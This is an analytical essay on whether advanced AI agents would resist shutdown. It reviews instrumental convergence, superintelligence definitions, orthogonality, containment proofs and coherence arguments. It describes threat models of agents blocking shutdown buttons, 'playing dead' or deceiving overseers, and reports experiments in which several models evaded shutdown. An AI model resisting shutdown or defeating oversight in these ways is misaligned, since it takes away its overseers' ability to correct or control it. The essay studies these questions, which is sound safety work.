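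The informal argument has a related gap, which Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. It needs an account of what it is for something to "promote" a goal. For example, staying on might promote the discovery of facts because it raises the probability of success, or because it fits the goal in some other way. Sharadin argues that neither sort of account supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence. The theorems define the best action by expected reward, so they don't need a separate idea of promotion. This largely avoids the difficulty, but only for agents that choose actions by expected reward.

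### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow addresses the claim about a wide range of goals more directly, by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. For example, suppose an agent can choose one of two sure outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and the value of each outcome is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and an average is less likely than a single value to be very high or very low. The coin toss is therefore the best choice only about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each sure outcome.

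Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, which supports part of Bostrom's thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this part, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds some tendency to preserve options, but no general bias towards seeking power over people. Disempowering people could close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent can like having options without doing everything possible to keep them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation states can seek power without obliterating all their competitors if they care even modestly about the people in those countries.

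In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. An agent that no longer exists can't affect how likely each outcome is. If it survives, it can keep those probabilities roughly the same by doing nothing, or it can act to change them. Extra options never lower the best expected utility available, so an agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well by surviving, and one with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival.

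This argument is better than counting end states because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the off state. But it assumes the agent can reproduce the effects of shutdown by doing nothing. Tarsney admits this is an idealisation, and it fits some shutdowns badly. An agent that blocks the button and then sits idle doesn't get the facts that a replacement on the same hardware would have found. It could allow the shutdown later, but it would have lost time and any resources it used to resist. The argument also doesn't establish how much the agent gains by surviving.

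It also isn't always possible to say which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth does better in the first position, where it is sure to get something it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would predict what agents with random goals tend to choose, because some choices depend on what sort of goals they have.

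The prediction is firmer when an agent could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would want that power, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. One agent can have such power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. But when overseers want to press a shutdown button and the agent wants to keep running, only one side can get its way.

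### From possible goals to trained ones

Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations are far more likely than others. Thorstad argues further using a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values Thorstad gives to these outcomes would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime.

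The same objection applies to counting only goals that are compatible with training. Suppose a person who has learned not to steal comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption implies that a goal favouring theft is just as likely as one favouring walking away, because neither would have changed the person's earlier behaviour. Thorstad thinks this is implausible for people and for leading AI models, because they learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them in new cases. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

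This seems right, and it removes the reason to take n/(n + 1) as a probability. But it doesn't show that training produces goals that favour shutdown. The agent in CoinRun also generalised from its training, and it learned to go to the end of the level. That goal wasn't picked at random from those compatible with its training, but it still wasn't the intended one. Thorstad allows that there might be a real, related problem, since current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and suggests that more experience of both would help.

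Training could also make goals that favour resistance more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with far-reaching goals of its own would cooperate during training, as a weak agent does with its overseers, and that the high rewards it earned would reinforce those goals. This is speculative, and it assumes that such goals arise. Still, the actual odds could be worse than a random draw would suggest, as well as better. Tarsney adds that the probability need not be very high to justify worry, and that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough.

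Tests of existing systems give some direct evidence about what training produces. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to answer later problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply.

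Newer systems have since surpassed these models, and interrupting a maths exercise is not much like stopping a catastrophe. But the results are useful because models in the same situation behaved very differently depending on their training and instructions, which a count of possible goals leaves out.

So the theorems support a claim about most possible goals, under certain ways of counting them, but the worry about shutdown is about the goals a trained system is likely to have. To apply the theorems to trained systems, researchers would need to know how often a given kind of training produces goals that favour continuing to operate, especially in situations unlike those in training, and how strongly those goals favour it. Clark says it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

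Repeated tests would help only if behaviour in the tests carried over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the new situation has nothing in common with training, whereas Gunter and colleagues consider one that is very similar. Suppose that in one environment every policy close enough to optimal is expected to shut down within N steps. Gunter and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies that are twice as close to optimal will do so within N + 1 steps, unless the agent "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles being shut down but that it can leave again. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and an agent that had always shut down in testing might then never do so.

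## What superintelligence means and what it adds to the argument

Tests of existing systems would also be a poor guide to a superintelligence if greater ability by itself made agents resist their overseers. People usually state the worry about shutdown for a superintelligence, which suggests that ability matters a great deal, but they use the word in several senses. None of these is the US administration's, which applies "Super Intelligence" to all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*

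### Three definitions

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is far better than people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". These domains presumably include computer security, psychology and strategy. A superintelligent fact-discovering agent would therefore know how being shut down would affect its goal, and would probably think of ways to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. This supplies the premise that the agent knows interference would set it back. It also supplies most of the premise that the agent can do something about interference, but not all of it, because even a brilliant agent can do little if it can't reach the wire or send an email.

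The definition doesn't settle the rest of the argument, because it doesn't specify what the intellect cares about, or whether it cares about anything. A system that answered every question better than any person but did nothing between questions would satisfy the definition.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put goals into the definition. After reviewing what psychologists have meant by intelligence, they propose that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they have the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which is at most 1. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of its scores in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate:

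Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's score in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. A superintelligence would be an agent that scored far above people.

Legg and Hutter accept that something could be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having an objective, but they set this possibility aside because nobody could observe or use such intelligence. They also reject any fixed limit on how far ahead the agent looks, since some task will always require looking further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

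A superintelligence in this sense pursues reward and can plan for the distant future, which nearly supplies the premise that the agent cares about what happens after its overseers might interfere. Whether interference would set it back still depends on the environment. A high-scoring agent avoids shutdown if shutdown ends the rewards, but shuts down if doing so earns the largest reward. The definition is also not evidence that the capable systems companies build will pursue goals. A company could build a system that proves theorems and writes software better than anyone, and that system might or might not be a superintelligence by this measure.

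A strategic definition would require only that an agent be able to defeat its overseers' precautions. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that an AI might overpower humanity by surpassing people in a few strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence in the usual sense. This definition identifies the ability that matters most for control, but it assumes what is in dispute. By definition, overseers could not restrain a superintelligence, so the real question becomes whether anyone will build one. Whether an agent counts as a superintelligence would also depend on the precautions, so the same agent could qualify in a laboratory with the button on the wall but not in one with the button behind a locked door.

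### What greater ability changes

The resistance inequality, (g − f)(U − P) > c, separates the effects of ability from those of the goal. Suppose a clumsy fact-discovering agent could lower its chance of shutdown only from 0.3 to 0.28, at a cost of 5 facts. With 80 facts at stake, its expected net gain from resisting would be 0.02 × 80 − 5 = −3.4 facts, so it doesn't resist. A far more capable agent might lower the chance to 0.01 at a cost of half a fact. Its expected net gain would be 0.29 × 80 − 0.5 = 22.7 facts, so it resists. The two agents have the same goal, but the second has a lower f and a lower c.

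Now suppose the overseers plan to replace the agent with another system that would find just as many facts. U and P are then both 100, so the left side of the inequality is zero however low f is. An agent that could prevent shutdown with certainty and without any loss would still gain nothing by doing so, because greater ability can't create a difference between U and P when the agent's goal values both outcomes equally.

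Superintelligence can widen an existing gap between the results of staying on and of being shut down. If a more capable agent would find 10,000 facts by staying on, and shutdown would still leave it with 20, it has much more to lose. More worryingly, ability can make a tiny gap matter. Suppose the total would be 100 facts if the agent stayed on and 99.9 if a replacement took over. Preventing a shutdown that has a 0.3 chance of happening would then gain the agent 0.03 facts on average. An ordinary agent that had to give up 5 facts to prevent the shutdown would not do so, but an agent that had to give up only 0.01 would. A goal that seemed harmless in a weak agent could therefore lead a strong one to resist shutdown, which is probably the most important thing superintelligence adds to the argument.

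Greater ability wouldn't weaken an agent's dislike of cutting wires, which counts towards c, but it might help the agent find a way to stay on without cutting any. A more capable agent would also learn faster, which matters if its designers are relying on it to remain unsure of its objective.

### Whether intelligence limits goals

The argument so far has treated an agent's ability and its goal as independent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting grains of sand. The thesis is about which agents are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

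Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis to argue for existential risk from AI. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis itself, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They find the claim about losing control plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible if the word means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

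Müller and Cannon don't think the argument works with a single meaning of intelligence either. People can question their goals and sometimes change them, so an agent with far more general intelligence should be able to do this too. But instrumental intelligence seems too narrow to be dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go, but it considers nothing beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version that realises "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". They ask why a system that can think that far beyond the game couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

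Häggström's (2021) *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* gives the most direct answer, arguing that all intelligence is instrumental. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but it wouldn't have to accept it. Intelligence also helps an agent reject false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim is false if the number of wins stays the same.

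Similarly, the agent could consider changing its goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already has, as in Bostrom's account of goal-content integrity. Häggström therefore expects it to change its goal rarely, mostly in special cases such as a threat from a stronger agent.

Häggström admits that this reasoning fails if three contested views in moral philosophy are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. These views have serious support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics, in which 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate.

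But Dung thinks internalism offers little protection, because it is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor could give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists would deny only that the professor sincerely makes the judgements. In the same way, a superintelligence could explain perfectly why killing is wrong and then kill people. An internalist would conclude only that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong.

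Häggström and Dung seem right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. However, they mostly assume an agent that already has a settled final goal, and Häggström concedes that this is somewhat circular. The better question is whether people could train a system to be generally capable without also shaping its goals. Dung points out that designers can train systems to excel at almost any reward, including a video game score that the system maximises by going round in circles forever. As Dung says, it is still an open question whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

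Better goals wouldn't ensure that an agent allows itself to be shut down. As Clark observed, an agent that cared about human welfare could still have a reason to weaken people's control over it.

### Whether a superintelligence would rethink its goal

Another reason to doubt that a superintelligence would simply keep the goal its designers gave it is that the goal may be too vague to keep. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers an agent that is supposed to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have to decide whether staples count, whether clips only 20 nanometres long count, and whether clips count if nobody can ever use them because all the people and paper have gone into making more clips. The fact-discovering agent would have similar trouble deciding whether the position of every speck of dust in its laboratory was a separate fact. Designers couldn't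 answer all such questions in advance, so the agent would have to work out for itself what its final goal was.

It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some further standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Without such a standard, any change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes that the agent could aim for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and desires until they fit together. Coherence would guide its reasoning without being another goal.

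Petersen then argues that this search could lead the agent to ethics. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry on. Software can copy itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen extends this backwards to the designers, whose purposes the agent inherits, and from them to everyone else. Finding a coherent goal would then mean reconciling the goals of all creatures, which is at least close to ethical reasoning, and the paperclip maker would end up making paperclips that are useful.

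Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, excluding agents whose goals are simple enough to specify exactly. Even 30% seems too high, because the inference from successors' loyalty to an agent to that agent's loyalty to its designers is weak. An agent has a reason to keep its successors loyal, since they will work for its present goal. It has no similar reason to be loyal to its designers unless it already cares about what they wanted.

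Totschnig (2020) argues more broadly in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. An agent understands its goal in terms of what it believes, so when its beliefs change, the meaning of the goal can change too. Stating the goal in exact technical terms doesn't prevent this, because those terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had told an agent to collect phlogiston, a substance that people then thought escaped from burning things. Once the agent learned that phlogiston doesn't exist, it would have to reinterpret the goal or abandon it. Totschnig doesn't find this reassuring, because nobody can predict how a superhuman agent would come to see the world.

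This is a good objection to assuming that a superintelligence would keep exactly its original goal, but it has less force against the argument about shutdown. The fact-discovering agent might change its mind many times about what counts as a fact, yet on nearly every interpretation it would discover more facts by staying on. Totschnig's argument also creates a problem for designers who find a goal that gives the agent no reason to resist, because the agent might later reinterpret that goal in a way that gives it a reason.

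### Whether anyone could prove an agent safe

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure could check every program for harmful actions before it runs. Such a check could help overseers who can't be sure what an agent will want. The paper's proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

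The proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Given any program T and input I, HaltHarm runs T on I where T can't affect the outside world. It then does something harmful, a step it reaches only if T stops. A checker that could always predict whether HaltHarm would do harm could therefore always predict whether T would stop. No procedure can do that, so no such checker can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program.

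The proof is correct, but it is about every possible program, and overseers need to know about only one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that predictably prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could design a superintelligent system not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

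This result is also not really about superintelligence. HaltHarm has no goals and needs no intelligence, and an ordinary computer with enough memory can run any program too. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without a proof that the next app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but the theorem doesn't show that it wouldn't.

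Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend getting around the theorem by building only systems that are certain to stop. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that if a neural network always stops and its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle test all 2^L inputs. A 300-bit input would already require more tests than there are atoms in the observable universe. It takes less computation to run every output through a judge program and replace any that it rejects with a harmless one. Putting the network in a loop, as developers do when they build an agent, removes the guarantee that the whole system stops, so the loop needs a limit as well.

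The judge would have to recognise resistance even in an email that misleads an overseer without containing a false sentence. Building such a judge may be as hard as giving the agent the right goal.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably at once, even across the class of all finite machines. Overseers could, however, give up completeness. A checker that approved only programs it could prove safe would reject many harmless ones but never approve a dangerous one. In practice, today's most capable systems are much harder to prove anything about than hand-written programs, for reasons that have little to do with the halting problem. Engineers know what they meant each part of a hand-written program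 to do, whereas these systems are enormous trained networks that nobody fully understands.

### Uneven abilities in late 2026

The best current systems are superhuman at some intellectual work and mediocre at other kinds, so whether they count as superintelligent depends on the definition. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The question, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. The next day OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and OpenAI released a solution to the other one as well.

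AI systems are also completing longer tasks. The independent evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

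The results are worse on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

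By Bostrom's definition, these systems aren't superintelligent, because they fall short of people in domains that matter. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, they would earn credit for environments where success is easy to score, but nobody can calculate the full sum, and a system with a high total could still have a serious weakness. Neither the proofs nor these tests show whether a system could defeat its overseers' precautions. Some ways of doing that resemble tasks AI already does well. Finding a flaw in the software that connects a shutdown button, for example, is a technical problem with a checkable answer, whereas deceiving a team of overseers for months is much more open-ended. A system might therefore be able to disable a poorly protected button well before it surpassed people at almost everything.

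## Goal-directedness as maximising expected utility

Whether a system that could disable its overseers would have any reason to do so depends on its goals, if it has any. The most exact definition of goal-directedness comes from decision theory, where an agent is goal-directed if it maximises expected utility, or at least chooses as if it did. People find this definition attractive partly because of a well-known argument that any sufficiently capable agent would meet it. But the definition is too broad, because a robot that does nothing but twitch also meets it.

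### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences between gambles amount to maximising expected utility. They do if and only if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
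3. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third option to the same gamble with B in place of A.
4. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

Suppose the best outcome for the fact-discovering agent is 100 facts, with a utility of 1, and the worst is none, with a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between getting 40 facts for certain and some gamble between 100 facts and none. If that gamble has a 60% chance of yielding 100 facts, then 40 facts have a utility of 0.6.

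If the agent faces a coin toss between 40 facts and 100 facts, Independence implies that replacing the 40 facts with the equally good gamble makes the coin toss neither better nor worse. After the replacement, the agent has a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 chance of 100 facts, which is also the expected utility of the original coin toss. Any gamble reduces to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

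So the utilities summarise the agent's preferences, and an agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating an expected utility. The theorem also doesn't specify what an "outcome" is, and much depends on how it is defined. An outcome could be the state of the world in December or the entire history of the world up to then.

### From money pumps to goals

The usual reason to expect a capable agent to satisfy the axioms is that violating them can leave it worse off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with what philosophers call a money pump. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If it has an apple, it will pay a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has the apple it started with and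 three cents less, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

Arguments of this kind are known as coherence arguments. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out how people use them to reach conclusions about AI, roughly as follows:

1. Unless one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.
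2. Sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one can represent sufficiently advanced agents as maximising expected utility.
4. Such agents are likely to be goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and potentially dangerous.

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) describes an argument for the second step. If people could spot an inconsistency that was hurting a much smarter agent, the agent could spot it too and correct it. It might leave some inconsistencies that weren't worth correcting, but people shouldn't expect to find any they could exploit.

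Thornley denies the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes which preferences count as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't involve dominated strategies. People also cite Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Thornley points out that these arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs, and it doesn't involve dominated strategies either.

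Some critics replied that Thornley used "coherence theorem" in an odd way. Thornley answered that the definition seems standard, and that the label doesn't matter because no theorem establishes the first step.

This seems right. The fruit trader loses money because its preferences are cyclic, and it takes further argument to show that an agent would lose by violating each of the other axioms. Completeness matters most, since Thornley has proposed deliberately building agents that violate it. But a defender could give up the claim about theorems and still hold that capable agents would mostly satisfy the axioms, because inconsistency tends to be wasteful. The more serious problem is with the fourth step.

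### A robot that only twitches

Shah's objection is that every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. Take any policy at all. For each history h and each action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and one that departs from it scores less. So the policy maximises this utility function, whatever the policy is.

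Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. None of them has a goal in any ordinary sense, but each one maximises expected utility. Nobody can run a money pump on them either, because it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them.

The twitching robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. A robot that was could be dangerous, because it would have a reason to keep itself running. If shutdown can cut a history short, this difference also affects which utility function fits the robot. Suppose each twitch scores one point and the robot could run for ten steps, but its overseers will switch it off after the third unless it spends that step blocking the switch. If it just keeps twitching, it scores 3. If it blocks the switch, it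 gives up one twitch but scores 2 + 7 = 9 overall. An agent that maximised this total would block the switch, so the twitching robot, which just keeps twitching, isn't maximising it.

The simplest repair is to score each whole history 1 if every action in it follows the policy and 0 otherwise. Twitching until somebody switches the robot off and twitching forever then both score 1. This makes U and P equal in the resistance inequality, so the robot gains nothing by resisting.

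The same method works for the policy "cut the wire on the first day, then search". Its utility function gives 1 to histories in which the agent cuts the wire on the first day and 0 to histories in which it leaves it alone. This agent resists and the robot doesn't, but both maximise expected utility. So if everything with a policy counts as goal-directed, knowing that an agent is goal-directed gives us no reason to expect it to resist its overseers.

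Shah argues that even the twitching robot could be intelligent. It might have an excellent model of the world and of how to change it, with no connection between that model and the twitching. Shah readily agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people, not a consequence of decision theory. Shah is disputing the claim that one can infer an agent's goals from its intelligence alone. The post doesn't dispute the separate claim that people are especially likely to build goal-directed agents.

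Under this construction, a utility function can also be slightly wrong without leading to a catastrophe. For example, a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest might mistakenly give 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The common worry about slightly wrong utility functions is about errors in goals, such as counting all facts when only useful ones matter.

### Outcomes and histories

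The argument regains much of its strength if utility depends only on states of the world. Shah's construction then fails, because it needs a utility function that can reward an action for its own sake.

Money-pump arguments also depend on this restriction. If the fruit trader cares about histories, it may like the history in which it swaps an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, paying three cents in total. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

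*A confusion about preference orderings* presents this as a dilemma for decision theory. If the theory is about fully specified histories, people should dismiss money pumps as a category error, yet many people take these famous arguments seriously. If it is about something less detailed, it should be clear what that is.

When utility depends only on the final state, the definition does rule out some behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) prove a small result of this kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Suppose a robot can move at every step to an archive, a laboratory or a library, and its policy is always to stay where it is. For staying in the archive to be optimal, the robot must value ending there at least as much as ending in either of the other rooms. The same reasoning applies to staying in the laboratory or the library, so the policy is optimal only if the robot values ending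 in all three rooms equally.

Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. They can allow some randomness in how one state leads to another, but the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, as any real agent would be. Still, the result shows that saying an agent maximises utility can be a substantial claim when utility is defined over final states.

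An agent that cares only about the final state wouldn't necessarily resist being switched off, since it could want to be off in that state.

The larger difficulty is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require an agent to care only about states. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would, and notes that a utility function over snapshots of the world can't capture everything people care about. For example, it could miss that an agent deceived its overseer along the way, because the deception might not change the final state. So the claim that capable agents care only about outcomes needs a separate argument.

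### Simple utility functions

Another way to restore the argument is to require a simple utility function. Writing down Shah's function for the agent with the random list means writing down the whole list, whereas "discover as many facts as possible" is much shorter. Shah partly accepts this. He thinks a utility function explicitly represented inside an agent must be fairly simple, and he would expect maximising it to lead to goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

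Requiring a simple utility function doesn't exclude the twitching robot, however, because a function that gives 1 to histories made up entirely of twitches is very short. Fernandez (2019) offers a better test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which is whether the utility function helps anyone predict the system. Two computer programs could predict the robot's behaviour. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible action, and picks the action that scores best under a function that favours whatever the robot actually brings about. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the utility function doesn't help.

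With a chess program, by contrast, it is usually easier to predict the next move by asking what one would do in its position to win than by working through the code by hand. Fernandez proposes that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats the system as maximising expected utility. Which program is shortest depends somewhat on the programming language, but changing the language alters the comparison of program lengths by at most a fixed amount.

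On this view, the utility function Shah constructs explains nothing, because one can write it down only after finding out what the robot does. Fernandez compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Fernandez also thinks most systems that pass the test would seek computing power and try to survive, because someone with the same goal in their position would.

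Shah replied that, as an argument about danger, this proves too much. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This counts more against Fernandez's looser version of the test, which depends on what is easiest for a particular observer, than against the stricter version about the shortest program. But a mouse, which isn't dangerous, might well pass the stricter version too. As another commenter suggested, the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the system is under the best model of it.

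Shah also saw Fernandez's proposal as compatible with the original objection, which was meant to get people to base their arguments on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation. That is a fair reading, because Fernandez's test picks out a much smaller class of agents than the theorem does. A defender of the old argument would therefore have to show that capable agents belong to the smaller class.

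### Whether agents drift towards having goals

Grace thinks that coherence arguments can help to show this. Shah is right that they don't logically rule out any behaviour, but they could still show that some kinds of behaviour are more likely than others. An agent that looks coherent from outside may also be incoherent inside. If the twitching robot twitches because its urges conflict, and it can notice and correct the conflict, its behaviour will change, even though an observer could have described the twitching as exactly what it wanted.

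A more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It chooses a basic membership at $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for restricting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. This would make sense if the assistant liked agreeing to things, for example. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

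Grace guesses that an agent that corrected itself in this way would end up much like it was before, only less conflicted. If it had been willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it would probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It would be much less likely to come to value the exact sequence of trades it had made, or something unrelated. It would also waste less effort, and so push harder towards whatever it wanted. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, each of whom spends a lot of effort undoing the last one's policies.

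It is unclear how strong this pressure would be. AI Impacts, on a page written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for the threat of exploitation to change an agent from within. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely losses have to be large enough for it to bother. It also has to be able to change its preferences, and to respond by doing so rather than by concluding that losing the money was fine because every trade was an improvement. The fruit trader might fail any of these conditions, and if nobody ever offered it all three trades, it would have little reason to change.

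Humans are good evidence that an intelligent agent can stay inconsistent for a long time. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people take a sure $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them then prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice only replaces an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so the switch violates independence, but people who make it often stand by it.

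In a comment on Grace's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows what it would mean for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximiser internally. Grace says that preferences are internal, but identifies them by the actions they tend to produce. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. One can prove things about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress.

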